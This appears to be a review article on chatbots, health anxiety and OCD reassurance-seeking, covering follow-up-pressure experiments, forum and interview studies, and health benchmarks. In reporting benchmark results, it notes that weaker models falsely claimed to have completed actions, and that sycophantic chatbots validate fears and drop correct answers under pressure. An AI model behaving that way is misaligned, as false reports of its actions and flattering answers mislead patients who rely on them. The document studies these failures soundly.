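Accuracy hardly changed when the user asked the models to check their answers without hinting at what to change. This is the best evidence in these experiments that asking again doesn't by itself make the medical answer worse. The researchers also turned off most of the randomness in the models' replies, so chance should have had little effect.

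The wording of the follow-up mattered for Claude Sonnet 4. Its accuracy fell to 81.5% when the user asked it to reread the question and verify its reasoning, and to 69.6% when asked to remove any assumptions. Manczak and colleagues say that neutral follow-ups caused little or no change, which is true of the other four models but not of Claude. Overall accuracy also doesn't show how many answers changed, since a model that corrects ten wrong answers and spoils ten right ones keeps the same score.

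The largest falls came when the user said they had found some relevant information. The researchers had asked a language model to write this information so that it was medically accurate and didn't contradict the right answer, but made another option seem plausible. A person with health anxiety could similarly paste in an accurate article about the early symptoms of brain tumours. The article would contain no new information about that person's own health, but the model might treat it as evidence. In the test, the user also asked the model to reconsider, which in an exam is a fairly strong hint that the first answer was wrong.

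Manczak's team found that in 85% of the combinations they tried, several misleading messages together did less damage than the sum of their separate effects. Some models recovered correct answers they would have lost after a single message. Kim's results seem to show the opposite, with models keeping fewer of their answers after each turn. Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Kim's team counted an answer as lost from the first time the model changed it, so their percentages could never rise. Manczak's team scored the latest answer, so a model could regain credit by returning to the right one. Both measures matter for a worried user, because a chatbot that changes its answer at the third question and corrects it at the fourth has still given them a reason to doubt it.

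### When the questions come from worry

In all these experiments, the user makes a false claim, suggests another answer, presses for care or asks for a check. None of them includes a frightened person who repeats the same question because the relief has worn off. The "double-check" message comes closest, but it expresses no fear and the user sends it only once, so its results can't show how a chatbot would respond to the sixth "are you sure it isn't a brain tumour?"

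In her test of ChatGPT for The Atlantic, Sage Lazzaro asked persistent, worried questions. Futurism quotes her account of one exchange in which ChatGPT first suggested seeing a doctor and, minutes later, described which organs fail when an infection leads to septic shock.

This could have happened without ChatGPT abandoning a correct answer or saying anything false. A worried person asks what might be causing the pain, then what happens if it's an infection, then what happens if the infection spreads. Suppose each of three steps towards septic shock has a 1 in 10 chance of following from the one before (invented figures again). The chance of reaching the last step is only 1 in 1,000, but by then the whole conversation is about it. A chatbot that answers each question accurately can still leave the person more frightened, especially if it doesn't remind them how unlikely the earlier steps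 were. Lazzaro's test had no comparison conversation with calm questions, so it can't show whether her worry changed the answers or whether ChatGPT would have given the same details to anyone who asked.

The scoring in the controlled experiments would also miss some of the changes that matter most to an anxious person. Ping's judge had instructions to accept a reply that softened its tone or added caveats, as long as the central medical claim stayed correct. That is sensible for detecting false claims, but the judge would record no change if a chatbot moved from "very unlikely" to "unlikely, though no one can rule it out". The person with headaches would probably notice at once. A reply that changed to "definitely not" could also pass.

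## What is known about people who use chatbots for reassurance?

Research on real people who keep asking chatbots for reassurance has only just begun. The direct evidence comes mainly from forum posts, interviews and individual cases, and more of it concerns OCD than health anxiety. There are larger studies of web searching and of chatbots that deliver therapy, but neither is quite the same as repeatedly asking a chatbot like ChatGPT about the same symptom.

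### Posts on an OCD forum

Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, searched an OCD forum on Reddit for posts containing "AI" or "ChatGPT", sorted them by relevance and analysed the first 100 that qualified. Of these, 31 described compulsions involving AI, 35 described obsessions about AI (such as a fear that it will destroy the world), and 38 were about something else. A few posts were in more than one group. The preprint says the posts were collected in January 2025 but counts 60 posts from 2025 and seven from 2026, so January 2026 seems more likely.

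Posters on an OCD forum used chatbots to get reassurance, to confess things they felt guilty about, and to make decisions for them. One person who was worried about being pregnant had been asking AI for reassurance. Posters often called their own chatbot use reassurance seeking, and many asked the forum how to stop. People on an OCD forum are more likely than others to know the term, so this doesn't mean that most people in a reassurance loop recognise that they are in one.

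Some posters used a chatbot to spare their family or friends. One suspected that their friends thought they were getting better, because the questions now went to ChatGPT. If this is common, relatives may lose the chance to push someone towards treatment and may also stop noticing that anything is wrong.

The posts differ on whether the reassurance helped. One person had felt more anxious since starting to use ChatGPT this way and wondered whether it was the cause. Another said it always got them out of an OCD spiral. One reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering their reassurance questions, and another said AI had encouraged their compulsions.

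Barkhuff concludes that generative AI in its current form harms people with OCD, but the posts can't establish this. Someone who can't stop asking a chatbot for reassurance has more reason to write about it than someone who asked once and felt better. Barkhuff was also the only person who categorised the posts, and describes the study as exploratory. The argument for harm rests mostly on earlier research into accommodation by relatives. We also can't read the 31 posts as a rate, because Barkhuff selected all 100 for mentioning AI.

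### Interviews with people who have OCD

*Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Mokhtar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 adults who said they had OCD. The interviews took place between May and December 2024 and covered digital technology in health care generally. Only one planned question was about AI, and it asked what participants thought of doctors or therapists using AI to guide treatment. Participants also mentioned AI at other points, but the study is more informative about trust in AI than about using it for reassurance.

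Many participants doubted that AI was accurate enough and felt it couldn't replace the reassurance they got from a clinician. One found it very comforting during a flare-up to hear from an expert that their symptoms didn't mean they were insane. Mokhtar and colleagues caution that people with OCD may value reassurance so highly partly because of the disorder. Distrust of chatbots may not keep someone from asking the same question repeatedly, since a person who doubts the first answer has a reason to ask again.

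*Examining the Roles of Technology Across the Health Care Journey* (2026) draws on the same 24 interviews and includes some contrasting views. One participant, who had felt dismissed when a clinician diagnosed their OCD, talked to an AI tool "a lot" about mental health and ideally wouldn't have talked to a human at all. Another looked for reassurance by searching Google and Reddit for situations like the one they feared. The interviews are now about two years old, and KFF's polls suggest that monthly use of AI for health information in the United States has grown a good deal since then.

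### Individual cases

Armstrong (2026), in *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, describes Hailey (a pseudonym), a woman in her mid-20s with generalised anxiety disorder and depression. Medication and individual therapy kept her symptoms fairly well under control. She began using ChatGPT in the summer of 2024, when her boss recommended it for emails to customers. Over the next two years she came to use it for about 90% of her professional emails. She also asked it what a partner's messages meant, whether graduate schools would accept her, and whether she and her ex-boyfriend would get back together.

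Hailey didn't ask about health, but she often asked for certainty about things ChatGPT couldn't know. She kept asking for predictions about graduate school even though they made her more distressed. She also knew about sycophancy and told ChatGPT not to "sugarcoat" its answers. Blunt answers seemed more credible to her, but she then doubted whether they were honest and asked, "Are you just saying that?" A less sycophantic chatbot might be more accurate and still not lead someone like her to ask less.

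She raised the problem herself in therapy, after noticing that she had lost confidence in her writing. When asked whether she had lost skill or only confidence, she decided it was mostly confidence, since she had managed without AI all through university. Armstrong doesn't describe a specific treatment for her use of ChatGPT or report whether she later used it less. The report contains no standardised measurements, and Armstrong doesn't claim that ChatGPT caused the change.

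*Can I Trust My Body?* (2026) gives a more favourable account. Its author studied their own use of ChatGPT for panic attacks over three years. They had previously relied mainly on search engines, and with ChatGPT they felt less caught in a cycle of looking up illnesses, comparing them with bodily sensations and growing more anxious. ChatGPT's explanations and reassurance often helped with milder symptoms. At least some of the conversations also taught the author something new, as questions about alcohol and medication led them to read about how anti-anxiety drugs work in the brain.

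The author still sometimes felt in danger after asking ChatGPT and friends or family for help. In one episode, ChatGPT advised against taking more medication unless a typical panic attack developed. It also fitted new information about how the author felt into its earlier explanation. This is a medical risk even if the reassurance works, because the new information might have pointed to a different cause.

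In an older case report, *Conversation-based AI for anxiety disorders*, Grosshans, Paul and colleagues (2024) describe a patient who began by using conversational AI to treat herself. They propose that chatbots might make it easier for people to seek ordinary medical help. Saini and Bailen worry that chatbots instead remove a reason to seek it. Chatbots could have either effect, depending on the person, and a handful of cases, including George Mallon's, can't show which is more common.

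### Comparisons with web search

Psychologists call a similar problem with search engines cyberchondria. It is excessive or repeated searching for health information that comes with more distress or health anxiety and continues despite the harm it does. *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety* cites a meta-analysis that found a strong correlation (0.63) between cyberchondria and health anxiety. Some of that correlation probably exists because the definition of cyberchondria already includes distress about health.

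How people feel after searching for symptoms online seems to depend on how anxious they already were. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025), a position paper on overcautious health answers from chatbots, cites a 2016 study by Doherty-Torstrick and colleagues in which people with high health anxiety felt more anxious after checking symptoms online, while people with low health anxiety felt relieved. In the gastroscopy study, even the most anxious patients felt better at first. This may be because a doctor who has just looked inside someone's stomach can rule out more than a web page can.

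A chatbot could be better or worse than a search engine for a worried person. Someone who searches for "headache" will find pages about tumours, whereas a chatbot can take the person's normal examination into account and give one answer. This may be why *Can I Trust My Body?* describes feeling less trapped. But one poster in Barkhuff's sample said that Googling also gave reassurance, and that ChatGPT was very hard to stop using because it went into specifics and would answer anything. Friars and Flynn, who are psychiatrists, make a similar argument in *Generative AI and reassurance-seeking in OCD* (2025), a short journal letter with no new data. They note that chatbots adapt each reply to the question and give none of the social cues that tell a person they have asked enough.

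*Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) directly compares how accurately people answer health questions with and without a chatbot, but it does not compare their anxiety. People who could use both a chatbot and web search answered 61.4% of questions correctly afterwards, compared with 65% in an earlier study that used the same tasks with web search alone. The researchers found no evidence of a significant decline. Participants who switched from the chatbot to web search did so mostly to verify what they had read. Verifying an answer once is sensible, but someone with health anxiety might do it every time, adding a second source of doubt.

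Search engines now often put an AI-written answer at the top of the page, so search engines and chatbots are becoming harder to separate. One of Barkhuff's posters said these answers sometimes led them into a new obsession, which they then asked the AI about. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* gives the example of a user worried about complications from a medical procedure. Google's AI Overview and Perplexity, an AI search engine, both gave answers that, according to the paper, could needlessly fuel health anxiety.

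### Trials of therapy chatbots

Randomised trials of chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy exercises give much better evidence of cause and effect than forum posts, but they test a different use from seeking reassurance. The results for anxiety are modest. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled eight studies and found no statistically significant improvement. Only one of those studies used exposure therapy, which might partly explain the result.

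Another meta-analysis, *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, estimated that AI-based chatbots reduced anxiety by 0.16 standard deviations and rule-based ones, which follow a script, by 0.33. The difference between the two was not statistically significant.

These programs are meant to teach people skills, so the trials don't show what happens when someone gets the same medical answer six times. But they suggest that constant availability isn't harmful in itself. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a small pilot study, students valued being able to message a therapy chatbot at midnight, and one said it had helped them calm down during "sort of a panic attack".

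### How chatbots might keep anxiety going

Clinicians have proposed explanations that go beyond this evidence. In a 2026 paper in npj Digital Medicine, Ashley Golden and Elias Aboujaoude presented a model of how general-purpose chatbots could perpetuate OCD and anxiety disorders. Aboujaoude, a psychiatrist at Stanford and Cedars-Sinai, explained their thinking to Hepburn in *Is AI Triggering Anxiety and OCD?*, an interview for the podcast CrisisTalk.

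Aboujaoude thinks a chatbot strengthens the reassurance loop because it relieves doubt immediately, so when the doubt returns, nothing slower will calm the person. The chatbot also tends to agree with beliefs that a therapist would challenge. He thinks perfectionism can work in a similar way. One of his patients used to spend three or four hours planning a business trip because he wanted the best possible route, connection and price. With a chatbot that could always suggest another improvement, planning took him 10 to 12 hours.

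Aboujaoude believes these milder effects are far more widespread than the suicides and psychoses that get most attention. He also thinks chatbots may cause anxiety in people who never had it, and he and his colleagues are now studying this. He heads patient care at an OCD clinic, so he is well placed to notice a new pattern, but he mostly sees people who are already unwell. He says 70% or more of the general population seem to use chatbots for emotional support. That is hard to reconcile with the KFF poll, in which 16% of US adults had asked a chatbot about mental health in the past year, although the two questions differ.

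Zaboski and colleagues propose a related model based on what they call therapeutic friction, the discomfort, delay and uncertainty that a person's surroundings leave in place, which gives them a chance to learn that they can cope. The amount of friction depends on how quickly an answer arrives, how fully it settles the doubt, how closely it fits the particular fear, how hard it is to get, and how often the person can get it. They suggest three ways chatbots might reduce this friction.

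Zaboski and colleagues think one draw of chatbots could be their apparent certainty, which acts as an exaggerated form of reassurance. Herring gull chicks similarly peck harder at an oversized painted beak than at a parent's real one. A relative answers once or twice, perhaps hesitantly, whereas a user can regenerate a chatbot's answer until it fits the doubt exactly. Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on the model, because one that hedges provides less certainty. A husband who says "of course it isn't a tumour" may well sound more certain than a chatbot that says "very unlikely".

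Sycophancy can also reinforce a health fear. If someone asks whether they could have caught HIV from a door handle, a chatbot that accepts the fear as reasonable might list remote possibilities in a soothing tone. That suggests to the person that the danger is worth discussing, whereas exposure treatment would have let them find out that nothing happened.

The remaining route is accommodation, in which the chatbot takes the place of a relative who answers the person's questions every night. Unlike a relative, it can't take part in the treatment plan and doesn't reliably detect when its answers are contributing to the problem.

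Zaboski and colleagues think the case is strongest for OCD. Their model may fit health anxiety less well, because only half of the people with health anxiety whom Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed said reassurance typically made them feel better.

### Anxious people may simply ask more

Even if people who use chatbots for reassurance turn out to be more anxious than others, their anxiety may have led them to seek reassurance, rather than the other way round (reverse causation). Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about their health, 100 of them have health anxiety, and the chatbot has no effect on anyone's anxiety. Suppose 60 of the anxious people ask the same question repeatedly, compared with 90 of the other 900. Then 60 of the 150 repeat askers, or 40%, have health anxiety, compared with 40 of the remaining 850, or about 5%. A survey would find health anxiety more than eight times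 as common among repeat askers.

There is some evidence that worry leads people to use these tools. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* cites a 2024 study by Wetzel and colleagues in which health anxiety reliably predicted the use of symptom-checker apps. Hailey used ChatGPT several times a day when she was applying to graduate schools or going through a breakup, but could go days without it when life was calmer. Something else can also cause both the worry and the questions, as Mallon's preliminary blood results did.

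None of this rules out harm, since in a reassurance loop both directions would operate at once.

Timing can also make a chatbot look more helpful than it is. People tend to ask when their fear is at its worst, and that fear usually subsides somewhat whatever they do. If the person with headaches rates their fear just before asking and again half an hour later, researchers may credit the chatbot with a drop that would have happened anyway. A chatbot that has no effect could therefore look harmful in a survey and helpful in a diary study.

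Direct evidence that generative AI causes cyberchondria "is not yet established", according to *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality*. *Alexithymia and Cyberchondria*, a review of research on cyberchondria in people who have difficulty identifying their feelings, included no studies of generative AI. Some surveys are in progress. In *OCD, Suicide, AI*, Smith invites people to take part in one on whether people with OCD use AI for reassurance, and whether those who do have more severe symptoms or more trouble with daily life. Such a survey could show how common the behaviour is, but not whether it makes OCD worse.

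### Tests that could separate cause from effect

Zaboski and colleagues state that no study has tested whether reassurance from AI weakens the learning that exposure treatment depends on. They make six predictions and describe a result that would count against each one.

| Prediction | Proposed test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The urge to ask returns sooner after reassurance from a chatbot than from a person | Compare similar episodes in the same people as they go about their lives | The urge returns no sooner after the chatbot |
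| The speed, certainty, specificity and repeatability of answers matter, whoever gives them | Vary these properties while keeping the source the same | Varying them makes no difference, or the source still matters when they are equal |
| Sycophantic replies weaken what people learn from exposure | Give a validating or non-committal reply between a patient's prediction and the outcome | Patients learn equally well after both replies |
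| Reducing reassurance from AI helps as much as reducing accommodation by relatives | Randomly add work on AI use to standard exposure treatment | The addition brings no extra benefit |
| AI use explains treatment results that patients' adherence does not | Follow patients week by week during treatment | No link remains after accounting for adherence |
| The purpose of AI use predicts treatment results better than the amount | Compare hours and number of queries with ratings of purpose | The amount predicts results at least as well |

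Comparing chatbot and human reassurance in the same person removes many differences between people, such as how anxious they generally are, but people still choose whom to ask. Someone might turn to a chatbot late at night, or after a partner has refused to answer, and the urge might return sooner for those reasons. Zaboski and colleagues would match episodes on the person's initial distress, which helps but doesn't account for every difference between episodes.

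Varying the answers is a stronger design because the researchers decide who gets which kind. They could give some people an immediate answer and others a delayed one, or let only some people regenerate it. If the urge to ask again returned sooner after fast, certain and endlessly repeatable answers, that would be good evidence that these properties matter, and developers would know which of them to change.

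The randomised treatment trial could show whether cutting down on AI reassurance helps people who already rely on it. To test the prediction that this helps as much as reducing accommodation by relatives, the trial would need another group of patients who received help with that instead. In the weekly study, patients may ask more questions during a bad week. If those questions then make the next week worse, the usual statistical adjustments can give a wrong estimate of either effect.

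Unrecorded chatbot use could distort even trials that don't study AI. If a patient asks a chatbot for reassurance during every exposure exercise and doesn't improve, researchers may conclude that the treatment failed. Zaboski and colleagues therefore want trials to record which product and version patients use, and what they use it for.

The last prediction affects what researchers should record. Mallon spent roughly 100 hours on a question that test results could settle. Another person might spend five minutes a day asking whether a headache is a tumour, but never go an evening without asking. Zaboski and colleagues are developing a clinical interview in which clinicians ask how the person knows when to stop, because someone using a chatbot for a task can stop when the task is finished, while someone seeking reassurance stops when the answer feels right. They are still testing whether clinicians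 can rate this reliably.

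## How are health conversations of several turns evaluated?

Because trials with patients are slow and new models come out every few months, developers rely mostly on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases with a fixed scoring method. Health benchmarks differ mainly in where the user's messages come from.

| Design | How it works | Errors it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
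| Fixed conversation | The model replies once to a conversation written in advance, and a grader scores the reply | Wrong, unsafe or incomplete advice at that point | Whatever the user would have done next |
| Simulated patient | A language model plays a patient who responds to the chatbot | Failing to ask for important facts, and mistakes that build up over several turns | Behaviour that the simulator doesn't reproduce |
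| Real people | Participants use a chatbot to make a decision | Misunderstandings, missing information and ignored advice | The effects of fear, if the symptoms are invented |

Most of these tests look for bad medical advice, including poor triage, which is the process of deciding how urgently someone needs care. Under-triage is advising less urgent care than a case needs, and over-triage is advising more.

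A test that looks only for false reassurance, or only for repeated reassurance, can lead developers to fix one problem at the expense of the other. To fix false reassurance, developers need to make the chatbot send more people to a doctor. But if it reassures the same healthy person six times, they need to make it help that person stop checking, and another suggestion to see a doctor could make the worry worse.

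### How HealthBench scores a reply

In 2025, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 fixed conversations between a model and either a member of the public or a health professional. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a language model generated most of them from situations that physicians had listed. Others came from physicians' attempts to provoke bad answers and from a Google collection of common health searches. A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote criteria for judging the reply to each conversation.

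*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) classified 3,692 of the benchmark's 5,000 conversations and counted 40.6% as multi-turn. Conversations across the whole benchmark average 2.6 turns and range from 1 to 19, according to *Beyond Single-Turn*. If the 40.6% holds for all 5,000, the multi-turn conversations average about five turns. If each message counts as a turn, that is only about three messages from the user, so few conversations are long enough for someone to ask the same thing six times.

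There are 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation, and GPT-4.1 judges whether a reply meets each one (*ClinConsensus* (2026) gives these details). Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the formula:

score = points for all the criteria the reply meets / total of the positive points available

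Negative criteria describe faults, so meeting one subtracts points. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, and a negative average counts as zero.

Suppose the person with headaches has just asked about a tumour for the sixth time, and each earlier reply listed the symptoms to watch for. The table shows how three possible replies score on four invented criteria.

| Criterion | Points | Full answer again | "Definitely not a tumour" | Short answer that mentions the repetition |
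|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the doctor's normal examination into account | +8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Lists symptoms that would need medical attention | +7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses calm, plain language | +5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Claims to rule out a tumour completely | −8 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Score out of 20 | | 100% | 25% | 65% |

These criteria penalise the false certainty, but they also reward repeating everything. The short answer loses 7 points for leaving out symptoms that the user has already read five times. If a physician added a criterion worth 10 points for acknowledging the repetition and asking about the worry, the maximum score would be 30 and the replies would score 67%, 17% and 77%. Which reply scores highest therefore depends on whether the physician who wrote the criteria thought about repetition.

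OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) lists the qualities that HealthBench and its successor assess, including accuracy, safety, communication, completeness and awareness of context. A criterion about repeated questions could fit under communication or context, but none appears in published summaries of HealthBench. The benchmark is open source, so a researcher could check by searching its criteria.

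An average can also hide an occasional very bad reply. Worst-of-k reliability measures this by having the model answer the same conversation k times and counting only the lowest score. Suppose 95% of a model's replies score 80% and the other 5% score 20%. Its average is 77%, but its expected worst score is 64% over six independent replies and 56% over ten. For someone who asks the same question in six new chats, the worst-of-six score is more informative than the average.

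### Whether to grade only the last reply

Graders could give credit for anything useful the model said earlier in the conversation. In the example, the short answer would then get the 7 points for the list of symptoms and score 100% on the original criteria.

*DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models support people in crisis, compares grading only the last reply with also giving credit for earlier ones. When earlier replies counted, another 13.5% of criteria were marked as met, but agreement with clinicians fell from 91.2% to 83.2%. This doesn't show that grading only the last reply is better, because the clinicians were told to grade that way, as the paper acknowledges. Counting earlier replies also helped some models more than others, so the choice of rule can affect which model appears best.

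The DistressBench team also asked clinicians to label each turn, hoping to find where conversations went wrong. The clinicians' agreement on these labels was about 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.64 on the last replies of the same conversations. The team withdrew the turn-by-turn analysis. Clinicians might find it similarly hard to agree on which of six reassuring replies was one too many.

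### Later benchmarks and recent scores

OpenAI followed HealthBench with HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models help clinicians with work such as documentation and research. *MDIA* (2026) reports that the benchmark's 525 tasks come from 15,079 conversations with clinicians, and that 22% include a second message from the user. But it also reports that the reference code for running the test passes only the user's last message to the model. If so, any repeated question would look like a new one to the model.

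The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports OpenAI's launch results. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8 and Grok 4.20 36.1. Answers written by physicians scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 when it ran inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for doctors. OpenAI designed the test and sells the product with the highest score, and the test uses clinicians' tasks, so the scores are weak evidence of how a model treats a frightened member of the public.

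OpenAI has since published results for GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free ChatGPT users. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI, wrote answers to representative health conversations, and other physicians compared these with the models' answers. Across 3,500 responses, the reviewers rated GPT-5.5 Instant higher than both the physicians and older models. It also missed fewer warning signs and asked for missing context more reliably. OpenAI says the share of ChatGPT's health replies that automated monitoring flagged for a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months. This monitoring wouldn't flag a correct answer that ChatGPT gave repeatedly.

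HealthBench's mostly synthetic conversations may also differ from what patients write. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real exchanges between patients and physicians, and compares the model's answers with the physicians'. Between the first question and the second follow-up, GPT-5 lost 11% of its initial performance and Claude Haiku lost 27.5%. The researchers suggest that models trained to give full, confident answers tend to treat social messages as opportunities for reassurance. This would fit the headache example well, but they offer it as an interpretation of the falling scores and did not test it separately.

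### Simulated patients

A simulated patient can answer a model's questions, whereas a fixed conversation limits the model to what the user has already written. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) compares how accurately models diagnose a case from a complete record and by questioning a simulated patient for up to 20 turns. Accuracy was 13 to 39 percentage points lower when the models had to ask questions, or roughly half what it was with the complete record. Almost all their questions were relevant, but they collected only 10 to 37% of the information that the test checked for. Depending on the model, 45 to 100% of conversations ended before the 20-turn limit.

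Chatbots that can book appointments or manage prescriptions also need to be tested on their actions. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,200 scenarios. Each simulated patient had a health record and a personality, and the chatbot had 15 tools for tasks such as booking a video appointment. Several language models scored each conversation from 1 to 5 in six areas, using 102 criteria based on clinicians' advice. The researchers work at Amazon Health AI, which has a commercial interest in this kind of assistant.

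Models differed most in triage, with pass rates from 32% for the weakest to 88% for the strongest. A common failure was carrying out a request without first asking about symptoms. For example, a chatbot might correctly book the appointment a patient asked for without finding out that the patient needed care much sooner. The weakest models also claimed to have done things they hadn't. The strongest models failed on clinical safety in 1 to 3% of cases, though the best overall score was 4.25 out of 5. When clinicians scored some of the same conversations, their scores closely matched the language models' scores 79 to 93% of the time.

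The same 102 criteria apply to every conversation, whereas Vatanparvar and colleagues say that only 14% of HealthBench's criteria are reusable. Using the same criteria throughout makes the test easier to extend, because someone could write one criterion about answering again without new information and apply it to all 1,200 scenarios.

The simulated patients would also have to keep asking, which they may not do naturally. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in too similar a style and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, so the chatbots succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also rated the chatbots more favourably than people did. These weren't medical tasks, but a simulated patient who accepts the first good answer would be a poor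 stand-in for someone in a reassurance loop. Developers can instruct a simulator to doubt every answer, but the results will then depend on how well the instructions describe anxious people.

### Why models do better alone than with people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth group used whatever they normally would at home, most often a search engine or a trusted source such as the NHS website.

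Each participant read up to two medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they based their choice on. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models and had GPT-4o play the participants in a separate simulation.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
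|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot were no better at choosing a level of care than those who used their own methods, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the group without a chatbot.

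Users never gave the models some of the information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the first message only partly described the problem. Users added more symptoms later in seven of the 16. Others asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model was likely to suggest.

Participants also often left out relevant conditions that the models had suggested. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, but participants named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant, and participants had trouble telling which ones to take seriously. Two users described symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly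 told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% may partly reflect the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition it named was on the physicians' list, so answers that named more conditions had more chances to match. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average. If the models named more when they worked alone, that would have raised their score. The gap was much smaller for the level of care, which is a fairer comparison because participants and models both had to choose just one.

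The simulated patients did better than people and varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either every time or never. Their results predicted people's choices of care only weakly and had no relationship with people's success at naming conditions. This comparison is stronger evidence against relying on simulation in health than the one on non-medical tasks, because the simulated and real users had the same scenarios and chatbots.

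The data come from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models might ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues point out that we can't assume this from higher benchmark scores. Their participants also weren't ill, so the study can't show how fear affects a conversation.

Another randomised trial, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, compared ChatGPT with Ada, a symptom-checking app. People's accuracy at choosing a level of care rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but did not change with ChatGPT. After using ChatGPT, they correctly recognised 8.1% of the cases that needed no medical care, down from 16.3%. They recognised more emergencies (90.9%, up from 68.2%), though this increase wasn't statistically significant. In these cases ChatGPT seems to have made people too cautious rather than falsely reassuring them.

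### The test of ChatGPT Health

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's health product within days of its launch in January. Clinicians wrote 60 short patient descriptions, or vignettes. There were two for each of 30 situations, one with only symptoms and history and one with findings such as blood results. The researchers varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether the message included someone else's opinion. This gave 16 versions of each vignette and 960 replies.

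ChatGPT Health had to advise staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department immediately. Three physicians had decided in advance which answer or answers were right. In clear emergencies, 33 of its 64 replies (51.6%) under-triaged the case by advising care within 24 to 48 hours.

Those 64 replies came from only four vignettes about two conditions. Severe asthma attacks accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, accounted for the other five. In a separate test of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 replies. So the study gives good evidence of a problem with some emergencies, but 51.6% isn't an estimate of how often the product misses emergencies in general.

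ChatGPT Health was also too cautious with 64.8% of the cases that could be managed at home, mostly by advising a routine appointment. It never sent these patients to an emergency department. It was too cautious with 95.3% of the home-care cases when the description gave only symptoms and history, compared with 34.4% when the description included objective findings. Many people with health anxiety can describe only symptoms, but the person with headaches can also report a normal examination, which might make unnecessary advice to see a doctor less likely.

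Some messages quoted a companion who played down the symptoms ("My friend said it's nothing serious"), and others quoted one who raised a false alarm. In cases where two levels of care were reasonable, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of replies with such a remark and 3.3% of those without. Ramaswamy and colleagues write in their abstract that most shifts were towards less urgent care after companions minimised symptoms. But only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and that count includes replies with either kind of remark and replies with neither. Nearly all the recommendations after a remark stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable. In clear cases, the remarks had no significant effect.

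The results show that other people's opinions can influence the advice, but they don't show how strongly a companion's false reassurance pushes it towards less care. Measuring that would require separate results for calm and alarmed companions.

### Criticism of the triage test

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study of ChatGPT Health was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company also argued that the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, whereas the researchers asked for one recommendation from one message.

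Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested whether the evaluation format affected the results. They gave one standard version of each of the 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The original prompt told the model to choose a letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question. The team compared this with prompts that let the model answer freely, and with vignettes rewritten to sound more like a patient.

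| Wording and type of answer | Under-triage in the four emergency vignettes | Accuracy in all 60 vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 16.7% | 81.8% |
| Original wording, free answer | 35.4% | 80.6% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 50.0% | 78.7% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 20.8% | 84.4% |

Every free answer that counted as under-triage was scored at the 24-to-48-hour level. The team reports that these answers usually advised same-day care, and an emergency department visit if, for instance, a blood sugar reading was high. The language models that scored the answers had to reduce this advice to one letter. Of all the free answers, 60% made more urgent care depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% included a question for the patient.

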